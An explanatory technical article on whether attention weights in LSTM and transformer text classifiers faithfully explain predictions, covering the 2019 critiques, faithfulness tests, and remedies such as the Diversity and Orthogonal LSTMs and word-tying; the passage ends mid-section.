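# Architectural and training changes proposed to make attention weights faithful

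## What would make attention weights a faithful explanation?

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many internal vectors into one by taking a weighted average. In a model that processes text, there is roughly one vector per word, and a position's attention weight is its vector's share of the average. The weights over one text are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Researchers and developers often display them as a heatmap, with darker shading behind the words that have larger weights. Readers can easily take the dark words to be the ones the model used to reach its answer.

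*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) cast doubt on that reading. Both changed the attention weights inside trained models and found that the predictions often stayed the same. The practice continued, however. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reviews both sides of the debate and then offers attention scores over the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation of the model's output. Other researchers treated the criticism as a design problem and tried to build or train models whose attention weights would faithfully explain their predictions.

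### The model most of these studies use

The standard test object is a text classifier with one attention layer on top of an LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network: it processes a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The notation here follows, with small simplifications, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*. Each word $w_t$ first becomes an embedding $e(w_t)$, a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs. The LSTM combines it with the result from the previous position:

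$$h_t = \text{LSTM}(e(w_t),\, h_{t-1})$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$. It mixes the word with its context, here everything to its left. Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional version, in which a second LSTM runs from right to left, so that each hidden state can carry information from the whole text. The attention layer then computes a score for each position, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

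$$s_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t + b), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

The model learns $v$, $W$ and $b$ in training together with everything else. Softmax never gives an exact zero, so every position keeps some share, however small. If the task involves a second text, such as a question about a passage, a hidden state from that text enters the score too. The last step forms the context vector $c$, the attention-weighted average of the hidden states, and passes it to a linear classifier:

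$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_o c)$$

Because the classifier is linear, $W_o c$ equals $\sum_t \alpha_t (W_o h_t)$. Each position therefore contributes its attention weight $\alpha_t$ times $W_o h_t$, the score its hidden state gives each label. An attention heatmap shows $\alpha_t$ but not $W_o h_t$.

An invented example shows why the omission matters. Suppose a classifier gives the words in the review "a dull film" weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and turns a single score into the probability that the review is good. If the three pushes are 0, −2.6 and 0, the score is −2.08 and the probability is 0.11. Swapping the first two weights raises the probability to 0.44. If the pushes are instead −1.9, −2.1 and −2.0, the probability is again 0.11, but the same swap raises it only to 0.13. The heatmap is identical in both cases, but the prediction depends much more on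 "dull" having the large weight in the first case than in the second.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no single set of attention weights. It stacks many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, so information also travels past the attention step. Producing one heatmap therefore requires selecting or averaging weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) averaged them over heads and layers to study instructions that forbid a language model to use a certain word. In the group of cases where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 1.1% of the attention when the model broke the instruction and 1.2% when it complied. The paper warns that such weights show how a model routes information but don't directly measure what it does with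 that information.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can aim for faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, or for plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person, whatever the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a case where an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A second network writes a sentence explaining each decision, having learned to do so from explanations written by people. Its sentences will tend to convince because it was trained on human explanations, but nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have when it has legal consequences.

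Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) point out in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* that a faithful explanation can also look implausible. If a classifier decided by counting exclamation marks, a faithful heatmap would highlight the exclamation marks and look wrong to a reader. An accurate account of how a model reached a wrong label is still faithful.

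By the usual criterion, attention weights are faithful if a higher weight means a greater effect on the prediction. This criterion doesn't specify whether the effect is that of a word or of the hidden state at its position. Heatmaps display the weight on the word, although the model applies it to the hidden state, and much of the later argument concerns this difference.

### What the 2019 studies found

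Jain and Wallace's model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with heavy attention on "waste". Keeping all other parameters fixed, they searched for a different set of attention weights and found one that emphasized other words, including "was", and still produced 0.01. They argue that the two words cannot both be chiefly responsible, so the original heatmap is misleading. They found many such cases, with some exceptions. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, apparently from a few telling words, changing the weights did change the output.

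Serrano and Smith asked an easier question, whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly. They used hierarchical recurrent models whose final attention layer covers the sentences of a document. From that layer, they removed the sentence vector with the highest weight and, separately, a random one. For 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. Redundancy probably explains part of this, since several sentences in a question about sports may each be enough to identify the topic.

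Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and had searched for substitutes separately for each text, whereas a real model computes the weights for all texts with one component, trained alongside the rest. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. In their own experiments, they could train whole models that imitated the original predictions with quite different weights. But when they imposed such weights on a simpler classifier with no access to context, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on film reviews was 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. Ordinary training evidently puts some real information about words into the weights, but other weights could still produce the same prediction, and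 Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that this should make anyone who wants a faithful explanation cautious.

### The tests

Later studies judge their remedies mostly with instruments from these papers.

The permutation test keeps the hidden states fixed, shuffles the attention weights among the positions and measures how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights 100 times per text and took the median total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the label probabilities before and after shuffling. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other labels. For the "waste" review, the median was 0.006.

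In the erasure test, Serrano and Smith set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, until the predicted label flipped. The fewer hidden states one has to remove, the better the ranking. They compared the attention order with a random baseline and a gradient-based order. For every model with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the label sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some later versions delete words from the input instead, which is a different and more demanding check on a heatmap.

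A third test compares attention with feature attribution scores, which are computed for each input word after training. Gradient scores measure how strongly the output would respond to a small change in a word's input vector, while leave-one-out scores come from deleting one word at a time. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37. Jain and Wallace concede that many unimportant words in arbitrary order can lower τ, and Mohankumar and colleagues switched to Pearson correlation for this reason. Changing the statistic does not solve another problem with the test. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why we shouldn't use gradients as the explanation instead of attention if they are good enough to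 judge attention by.

The fourth instrument measures plausibility, which is how well the attention weights agree with a human rationale, the set of words an annotator marked as the reason for a label. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, can measure this agreement. Here it is the probability that a random word in the rationale has a higher weight than a random word outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A model could score 1 and still base its prediction on something else.

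None of the first three shows the model's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes every measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions, and calls validating these measures an open problem.

### Two diagnoses

The weights matter so little in an ordinary LSTM classifier because, according to Mohankumar and colleagues, the hidden states are too alike. The context vector is a weighted average of the hidden states, so when they all point in nearly the same direction (the paper calls this high conicity), very different weights produce nearly the same context vector and hence the same prediction. This is the second case of the "dull film" example, where every position pushes about equally hard, so it hardly matters which one has the large share.

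The other diagnosis is that a hidden state does not stand for its own word. Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders spread the signal from a few informative words over many positions. Researchers in machine translation had already seen attention line up with the neighbour of the correct word for a similar reason. To test their suspicion, Serrano and Smith compared models with a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder that mixes in only close neighbours, and no encoder, where the attention layer works directly on the word embeddings. Labels flipped after far fewer removals as the context shrank. Without an encoder, the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. Jain and Wallace's results fit this account, since attention's agreement with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the LSTM with a layer that transforms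 each word separately.

Dropping the encoder was an available remedy from the start, but it makes models less accurate. In Serrano and Smith's models with a single attention layer over words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by between 3.2 and 6.4 percentage points on the four datasets. The loss is much larger on tasks that depend on word order. On the simplest of the bAbI question-answering tasks, which ask for facts such as where a person in a short story is, Mohankumar and colleagues report 99.1% accuracy for the LSTM and 42.0% for a model with attention over context-free word vectors. Researchers wanted a model that keeps the context and still has weights people can interpret. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020), for example, keeps the recurrent network and adds a word-level training objective.

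The two faults can occur separately, so fixing the first may not fix the second. An encoder might give every position a distinct vector but store each word's content one position to the right. Shuffling the attention weights would then change the prediction, but the heatmap would still highlight the wrong words.

Researchers have tried several ways to make attention weights faithful. Some make the hidden states differ from one another or tie each state to its own word. Others use sparse attention, which can set weights to exactly zero, add a training loss that rewards faithful weights, or train the weights to match human rationales. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several of these remedies.

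## Does making hidden states less alike make attention weights matter?

An ordinary LSTM classifier does almost as well without learned attention weights as with them. In *Order in the Court*, bidirectional LSTM models that gave every position the same weight classified 87.4% of film reviews correctly, against 87.2% for models with learned weights. On the other four datasets, learned weights added between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points. This fits Mohankumar and colleagues' explanation that if the hidden states are nearly interchangeable, every weighted average of them is about the same. It doesn't prove that explanation, because an even average of quite different states may also be enough to classify a review.

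To fix this, they tried two ways of making the hidden states less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the network's equations, while the Diversity LSTM keeps them and adds a penalty in training.

### Conicity

To measure how alike the states are, Mohankumar and colleagues use conicity. For the $m$ hidden states of a text, one computes their mean, takes the cosine between each state and that mean, and averages the cosines:

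$$\bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad \text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. High conicity means that the states and the context vector lie in a narrow cone around the states' mean.

Swapping attention weights can change a prediction more when the hidden states are less alike, as in this example of a two-word text whose hidden states have two numbers each. Suppose the classifier weights are (2, 1), so the score is twice the first number of the context vector plus the second, and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If the states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their conicity is 0.995. The context vector is (1, 0.08), the score is 2.08 and the probability of the positive label is 0.889. Swapping the attention weights changes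 the context vector to (1, −0.08), and the probability falls only slightly, to 0.872. If the states are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), their conicity is 0.71. The same swap changes the context vector from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) and the probability from 0.870 to 0.750.

However, conicity doesn't measure length. The states (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) point in the same direction, so their conicity is 1, yet swapping the weights lowers the probability from 0.861 to 0.594 because one state is ten times as long. Conicity also doesn't depend on how the classifier scores the states. The states (1, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles, with a conicity of 0.67, but the classifier gives each a score of 2, so the probability is 0.881 whatever the weights are. Low conicity makes it more likely that the attention weights matter, but doesn't guarantee it.

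Mohankumar and colleagues measured conicity on 12 datasets, counting the three bAbI question-answering tasks as one. Eight are for text classification: four sets of reviews, two sets of hospital records, tweets that may report a drug's side effect, and newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey. The other four pair two texts. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and in bAbI and CNN, it answers questions about a passage. The ordinary LSTM's hidden states were clearly more alike than chance would make them. Their average conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77, while that of vectors with random directions in the same space ranged from 0.02 on the hospital records to 0.30 on QQP, where the texts are short.

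### The Orthogonal LSTM

An LSTM keeps an internal memory cell and computes each hidden state from it. The Orthogonal LSTM adds one step. It takes the state the LSTM would normally produce, $\hat h_t$, and subtracts whatever part of it lies along the sum of the earlier states:

$$u_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top u_t}{u_t^\top u_t}\, u_t$$

The hidden state left after the subtraction is at right angles to $u_t$. Mohankumar and colleagues describe $u_t$ as the mean of the earlier states, but their formula uses the sum. The result is the same either way, because the mean and the sum point in the same direction and the subtraction depends only on direction. The network then uses the resulting state in its computation for the next word. The memory cell doesn't go through the subtraction, so the network can still carry context forward in it.

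The step resembles the Gram–Schmidt process, the textbook method for making a set of vectors perpendicular. Gram–Schmidt would make each new state perpendicular to every earlier state, whereas this step only makes it perpendicular to their sum. If the first two states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third can be (0.7, −0.7), which is perpendicular to their sum (1, 1) but has a cosine of 0.71 with the first state. Full Gram–Schmidt would also fail on long texts. The hidden states have 256 numbers on most of the datasets, and a 256-dimensional space has only room for 256 mutually perpendicular directions, so every state from the 257th word onwards would be zero.

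The weaker condition is still enough to fix the conicity if all states have the same length $r$. Write $S_t$ for the sum of the first $t$ states. Because $h_t$ is perpendicular to $S_{t-1}$, Pythagoras' theorem gives $|S_t|^2 = |S_{t-1}|^2 + r^2$, and therefore $|S_m| = r\sqrt m$. The mean of the states points along $S_m$, so

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{h_i^\top S_m}{r\,|S_m|} = \frac{|S_m|}{m\,r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

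If the hidden states are perpendicular and equal in length, their conicity (the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states) is 0.25 for 16 words and 0.05 for 400. Random vectors give about the same values, because two random vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. On the short texts of SNLI, the Orthogonal LSTM and the random vectors both had a conicity of 0.27. On the hospital records, the Orthogonal LSTM had a conicity of 0.12 and the random vectors 0.02. The Orthogonal LSTM's equations allow such a gap because they don't keep the states equal in length.

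### The Diversity LSTM

The Diversity LSTM is an ordinary LSTM with a different training loss:

$$L = -\log p(y) + \lambda \cdot \text{conicity}(H)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of diversity relative to accuracy. The formula in the paper has $-p$ instead of $-\log p$. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text refers to the log-likelihood and the conference slides refer to cross-entropy. Mohankumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for SNLI, 0.2 for CNN and 0.5 elsewhere. For tasks with two texts, the penalty covers only the text that the attention layer reads.

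At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is substantial. On SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20, which lowers the loss by 0.24. Getting the same reduction from the first term of the loss would require raising the probability of the correct label from 0.70 to 0.89. Across the datasets, conicity fell by 70.6% to 93.2%.

On several datasets conicity fell well below the random value, for example to 0.04 on QQP, where random directions give 0.30. For $m$ states of equal length $r$, conicity is the length of their sum divided by $mr$, so a value this low means that the states partly cancel each other out. This can happen even if the states are not very diverse. If 51 of 100 equally long states point in one direction and 49 in the opposite one, the conicity is 0.02, although there are only two directions among them. In a sentiment classifier, the two directions might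 stand for "positive" and "negative". Shuffling the attention weights would then affect the output whenever it moved weight from one group to the other, so the model could pass the permutation test without having a distinct state for every word. The averages in the paper are compatible with both this two-direction arrangement and a more even spread.

### Shuffling and erasing

When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in the permutation test, the outputs of both new models changed considerably, while the ordinary LSTM's output hardly changed on several datasets. As intended, training had pushed the hidden states apart, and the prediction came to depend on which state had which weight. This result is unsurprising, because low conicity was itself a training target. The test does not show whether the weights are faithful to words, because shuffling moves weights between hidden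 states.

Erasure is more informative because it tests whether the prediction depends on the states with the largest attention weights. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM kept its predicted label until a large fraction of the states had been erased, so states with low attention weights were still contributing a good deal. In the Diversity and Orthogonal models, the label changed much sooner. The exception was paraphrase detection, where the label still changed late. Mohankumar and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a model has to read the whole of a question to decide whether it means the same as another. Question answering left less room for improvement because the ordinary LSTM already attended to the answer word in the passage, and it could no longer give the answer once that word's state was erased.

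Better ranking may not be the only reason the model's decision flips sooner. When the hidden states differ more, removing a few of them can move the context vector further, whatever the order of removal. Comparing two orders within the same model is fairer, but Mohankumar and colleagues compared attention only with a random order, not with the gradient-based order that had beaten attention in Serrano and Smith's models. Their results show that attention in a Diversity LSTM points to influential states, but not that it finds them as well as gradients would.

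### From hidden states to words

A heatmap shows words, so Mohankumar and colleagues also asked whether the words with large weights were ones the model needed. They trained a second network to extract a short rationale from each text in the classification datasets, with the reward

$$R = p(y \mid Z) - \beta\,|Z|$$

where $Z$ is the set of extracted words, $|Z|$ its length and $\beta$ the price of each additional word. The network thus looks for a few words from which the classifier can still find the correct label. No human annotator is involved, so this is a different thing from a human rationale. With only the extracted words as input, the classifiers stayed within 5% of their accuracy on full texts.

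The Diversity LSTM gave a larger share of its attention to its extracted rationales than the ordinary LSTM gave to its own, with a mean relative increase of 53.5% across eight datasets. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, the share rose from 0.472 to 0.761. The rise on the tweets, from 0.284 to 0.764, raises the average, which would be 37% without them.

The rationales also differ in length between the two models, and a longer rationale receives more attention even if the weights are uniform. Adjusting for length strengthens the result on SST, where the rationale shrank from 24.0% to 17.5% of the text while its share of attention grew from 0.348 to 0.624. The adjustment reverses the result on the Amazon reviews, where the rationale grew from 16.2% to 24.0% of the text but its share of attention grew only from 0.346 to 0.396, so the average word in the rationale received less attention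 than before. Anemia, one of the two sets of hospital records, shows almost no change after the adjustment.

The correlation with gradients rose too. Mohankumar and colleagues turned the gradient scores into a distribution over the words of each text and computed its Pearson correlation with the attention weights. It increased on 13 of the 14 tasks, counting the bAbI tasks separately:

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM |
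|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| QQP | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| CNN | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| SNLI | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The average relative increase was 64.8%, but bAbI 2 and QQP account for much of it, and the median was only about 31%. The correlation fell only on SNLI, where the correlation with integrated gradients also fell, from 0.38 to 0.26. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. On the tweets, the correlation with gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.80, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, worsened from 0.08 to 0.12.

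*Order in the Court* cites this comparison as an example of a practice researchers should give up. Its own experiments compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP, all of which score input words after training. The average Kendall's τ between these methods, excluding closely related pairs, was 0.43 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. If established methods disagree this much, none of them can serve as the standard for the rest, and a higher correlation with gradients shows only that two rankings have become more similar. The objection is fair, but a rise on 13 of 14 tasks still needs an explanation. The states of the Diversity LSTM may carry less of their neighbours' content, which would bring the weight on a state closer to the influence of its word. The penalty doesn't require this, because it never refers to the words. Tutek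 and Šnajder's word-level objective addresses that link more directly.

### What people see

The ordinary LSTM gave a surprising amount of attention to punctuation. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks) but received 28.6% of the attention. In the Diversity LSTM, this fell to 3.1%. Punctuation's share of attention also fell from 23.0% to 3.4% on QQP and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon, where it was still above punctuation's 10.5% share of tokens. Adjectives, which often decide whether a review is favourable, received 49.3% more attention in the Diversity LSTM on average across the four review datasets.

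This makes the heatmaps easier to believe, but the old heatmaps weren't necessarily wrong about the hidden states. A left-to-right LSTM has processed the whole sentence by the time it reaches the full stop, so the state there may well hold a useful summary. A large weight on the full stop would then correctly mark an important state, and would mislead only readers who thought it meant the punctuation mark itself was important.

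To test plausibility directly, Mohankumar and colleagues drew 200 examples from each of four datasets and showed annotators the text, the predictions and the heatmaps of both models. The 15 annotators were in-house computer science graduates. Three annotators judged each example or could skip it, and the majority decided. They chose the Diversity LSTM's heatmap as the better explanation overall in 72.3% of cases on Yelp, 62.2% on SNLI, 88.4% on QQP and 99.0% on the first bAbI task. They also preferred it on every dataset when asked which heatmap covered all the necessary words and which avoided unnecessary ones.

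The annotators could not see how the models computed their predictions, so their votes are evidence only about plausibility. On SNLI, people preferred the new heatmaps even though the correlation between attention and gradients had fallen. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the two kinds of evidence disagree on at least this dataset, and human votes cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

### Accuracy

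Mohankumar and colleagues describe the new models as comparable in accuracy to the ordinary LSTM. Interpreting that result requires a baseline for each task, which their context-free network provides. The table gives accuracy in percent for ten of the tasks.

| Task | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | Context-free network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 |
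| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 |
| Amazon | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 |
| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 |
| Tweets | 87.02 | 87.04 | 83.20 | 80.60 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 |
| bAbI 3 | 47.70 | 50.90 | 51.20 | 31.60 |
| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 |

On SST, context improved accuracy by 1.74 points, and both new models lost all of that gain. The Diversity LSTM lost 1.84 points, which put it slightly below the context-free network's 80.05%, and the Orthogonal LSTM scored exactly the same as the context-free network. On IMDB, context added 1.20 points, of which the Diversity LSTM kept 0.25. Comparable accuracy on these two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model still uses context, and anyone who cared only about interpretable weights could have removed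 the encoder and lost about as much accuracy.

The case for the Diversity LSTM is much stronger on tasks where context matters more. On Amazon reviews, it kept 5.02 of the 5.85 points by which the ordinary LSTM beats the context-free network, and on the diabetes records and the tweets it kept nearly all of that advantage. It solved the first bAbI task completely. The clearest loss is on CNN, the hardest reading task of the set, where accuracy fell by 4.88 points, about a fifth of what context had contributed.

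The Orthogonal LSTM's accuracy is less predictable. It lost 8.77 points on CNN and more than 5 on the diabetes records, perhaps because its constraint applies at every word even when this hurts accuracy, while a penalty lets training trade diversity against accuracy. Yet it gained 16 points on bAbI 2, which requires combining two facts from a passage. Mohankumar and colleagues do not explain the gain. They report one accuracy figure per model and task, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to say how much of such a gain would recur.

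### Replications and transformers

These figures all come from the original paper. In ReScience C, a journal for replications, Bouwman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducibility study*, examined whether enforced diversity improves transparency. Kacper Kubara's code repository, a modified copy of the code by Mohankumar and colleagues, contains another reproduction and extends the idea to transformers. It includes an ordinary transformer and a "diversity transformer" for the English classification datasets and for further data labelled as English, German, French and Japanese, along with a script that runs the experiments five times. The repository's description has instructions for running these experiments but no results.

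Mohankumar and colleagues named transformers as future work. Applying the penalty to a transformer is less simple than applying it to the LSTM classifier, which has only one place for it, because every transformer layer produces new states that the next layer's attention takes as input.

The attention weights in a transformer also matter before any change to its hidden states. When *Order in the Court* replaced the learned weights in DistilBERT with uniform ones, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 59.9% on MultiNLI and from 87.1% to 77.0% on SNLI, both sentence-pair tasks. On the two film-review datasets, it fell by at most 1.9 points. A transformer uses attention to move information between words, so uniform weights damage the encoder as well as the final summary. Despite this dependence, the transformer's attention agreed no more closely with other methods' rankings of the words than the LSTM's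 did. Attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per input word, had an average τ of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, against 0.18 for the LSTM's raw weights.

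## Does tying each hidden state to its own word help?

Tutek and Šnajder attribute the weak link between a hidden state and its word to how classifiers are trained. The training objective depends only on the label, so it does not reward keeping information about a word at that word's position. An LSTM also tends to lose information because the gates that control what passes from one step to the next are rarely fully open. Training can therefore produce an encoder that drops most of what distinguishes one word from another and copies the evidence for the label to many positions. The state at "the" may then contain little about "the" but a good deal about whether the review is favourable.

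### Four ways to keep a word in its hidden state

Tutek and Šnajder tried four changes to a one-layer bidirectional LSTM classifier. Write $e_t$ for the embedding of the word at position $t$ and $r_t$ for the LSTM's output there. In the base model, the hidden state $h_t$ is simply $r_t$. Concatenation places the two vectors end to end, and a residual connection adds them:

$$h_t = [\,r_t\,;\,e_t\,] \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_t = e_t + r_t$$

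Both changes put the embedding into the state, but neither restricts $r_t$. After concatenation, the later layers could even set their weights on the embedding half to zero, which would bring back the base model. Tutek and Šnajder use both as baselines for their main proposals, tying and masked-word training.

Tying leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

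Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each direction of the LSTM produces 150 numbers, so that the combined state matches the 300 numbers of an embedding. The difference $h_t - e_t$ is the change the encoder makes to the word. Tying penalizes this difference, while a residual connection does not restrict it. If the penalty were strong enough to make every state equal its embedding, the result would be the classifier without an encoder that Serrano and Smith had already tested. The value of $\delta$ therefore places the model between an ordinary LSTM and one with no encoder. Keeping the difference small also keeps the encoder from storing a word at its neighbour's position, a fault that shuffling the weights cannot reveal.

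The fourth change adds a second task, masked-word prediction, which is familiar from the training of the transformer BERT. In an extra pass over each text, the procedure selects 15% of the words at random and mostly hides them. The same LSTM produces a state $\tilde h_t$ at each selected position, and a linear layer guesses the original word:

$$p(w_t = v) = \frac{\exp(e_v^\top \tilde h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u^\top \tilde h_t)}$$

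The sum runs over the vocabulary. The linear layer uses the word embeddings as its weights, and training does not change them. If it did, the layer could learn different weights, and the model could solve the task with states that don't resemble the embeddings. With frozen embeddings, the model can guess well only if the state has a large dot product with the missing word's embedding. Masked-word training is still less direct than tying, because a hidden word's state has to draw on the neighbours. The task therefore rewards moving information between positions as well as keeping it in place.

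### What one position predicts by itself

To see where the label signal sits, Tutek and Šnajder used the split by position described earlier, with a bias term $b$ added. With two labels, the output is a single score, the logit. The attention weights add up to 1, so the bias can go inside the sum:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t W h_t + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(W h_t + b)$$

Each position thus has its own logit, $z_t = W h_t + b$, and the final logit is the attention-weighted average of these logits. Converting $z_t$ into a probability gives the prediction the model would make if position $t$ had all the attention. The final logit lies between the smallest and largest $z_t$.

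In the "dull film" example, the pushes 0, −2.6 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.93 and 0.50 for the negative label, so only "dull" predicts the label. The pushes −1.9, −2.1 and −2.0 correspond to 0.87, 0.89 and 0.88, so each word predicts the label by itself. The average probability is 0.64 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

Real models showed the second pattern. In one sentence from SST, nearly every position in the base model gave about the same probability as the whole sentence, even at neutral words. After tying, the neutral words had probabilities near 0.5, and only a few positions could have produced the same confident answer. The average probability across words on SST fell from 0.712 in the base model to 0.586 with tying and 0.630 with masked-word training. Tutek and Šnajder prefer a lower average as long as the classifier stays accurate. An average of 0.5 would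 be too low, because the words that decide the label should be above it.

In Tutek and Šnajder's other examples, when the base model was unsure of the label, its per-word probabilities looked much like those of the changed models. They suspect that the signal spreads only when the model is confident. Tying also didn't make the classifier better at interpreting sentences. All versions wrongly classified a sentence about people who like difficult films as negative, apparently because of the word "difficult".

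### Shuffled weights and accuracy

If fewer positions can each produce the prediction on their own, shuffling the attention weights should do more damage. Tutek and Šnajder measured the damage as the drop in F1 instead of the change in probability. The table shows their results for additive attention, the tanh-based scoring described earlier, averaged over five training runs. Each cell gives F1 in percent, with the points lost after shuffling in brackets.

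| Dataset | Base | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (5.0) | 83.7 (4.7) | 83.5 (18.0) | 82.8 (15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (3.9) | 95.9 (2.6) | 95.0 (14.6) | 95.2 (6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (14.1) | 91.3 (28.2) | 91.4 (43.2) | 91.5 (66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (13.4) | 88.3 (14.0) | 87.1 (43.3) | 87.5 (26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (22.4) | 92.8 (22.2) | 91.3 (27.6) | 89.7 (37.7) |

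Tying increased the loss from shuffling on all five datasets, and did so again with dot-product attention, which scores each state by its dot product with a learned vector. Concatenation made a clear difference only on the newsgroup posts, and the residual connection performed similarly. Masked-word training was less reliable than tying. With dot-product attention, the resulting model was slightly less sensitive to shuffling than the base model on SST (a loss of 5.4 points against 6.5) and IMDB (18.5 against 22.9).

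The dot-product results also depended on the starting values used in training. With PyTorch's defaults, this attention always became uniform during training, and shuffling equal weights changes nothing. Tutek and Šnajder got useful weights only after drawing larger random starting values. A model can therefore fail the permutation test because its attention never learned anything, regardless of its hidden states.

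F1 can also exaggerate the damage. On the anemia records, the tied model with dot-product attention fell from an F1 of 91.0 to 0 when every position received the same weight. An F1 of 0 means that the model correctly identified no positive cases. The records average about 1,900 words, most of them presumably neutral. If the neutral states favor the negative label even slightly, weighting all positions equally can make the model label every record negative. Tutek and Šnajder left out the diabetes records because every change to the weights produced an F1 of 0.

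Tutek and Šnajder also ran an experiment like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, training a second model to copy the first model's predictions with different attention weights. The masked-word model was harder to copy, since agreement between the predictions fell more as the attention moved further from the original. Tutek and Šnajder draw few conclusions from this because a model that must copy another's mistakes is likely to use similar patterns in the data, so the setup may itself discourage very different weights.

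The drop in F1 from tying looks small, at most 1.2 points with additive attention and 1.7 with dot-product attention. As with the Diversity LSTM, however, one can barely tell from scores on such datasets whether the model still uses context. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* reports results for a classifier that processes each word separately, with additive attention on top. Its macro F1 (F1 averaged over the labels) was 0.76 on SST, 0.88 on IMDB and 0.87 on the anemia records, against 0.75, 0.89 and 0.89 for a bidirectional LSTM. The question-answering tasks that Mohankumar and colleagues used would be a better test, but Tutek and Šnajder only tested models that classify single texts.

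### Storing the word and carrying the label

To check whether the hidden states retained information about their words, Tutek and Šnajder estimated the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states. Mutual information is 0 if neither helps predict the other, and it grows as one better predicts the other. It is hard to compute for continuous vectors, so they took up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, grouped the embeddings and the hidden states separately into 1,000 clusters each, and compared the cluster labels. The table gives the estimates for the most frequent words beside the average per-word probabilities, all for additive attention.

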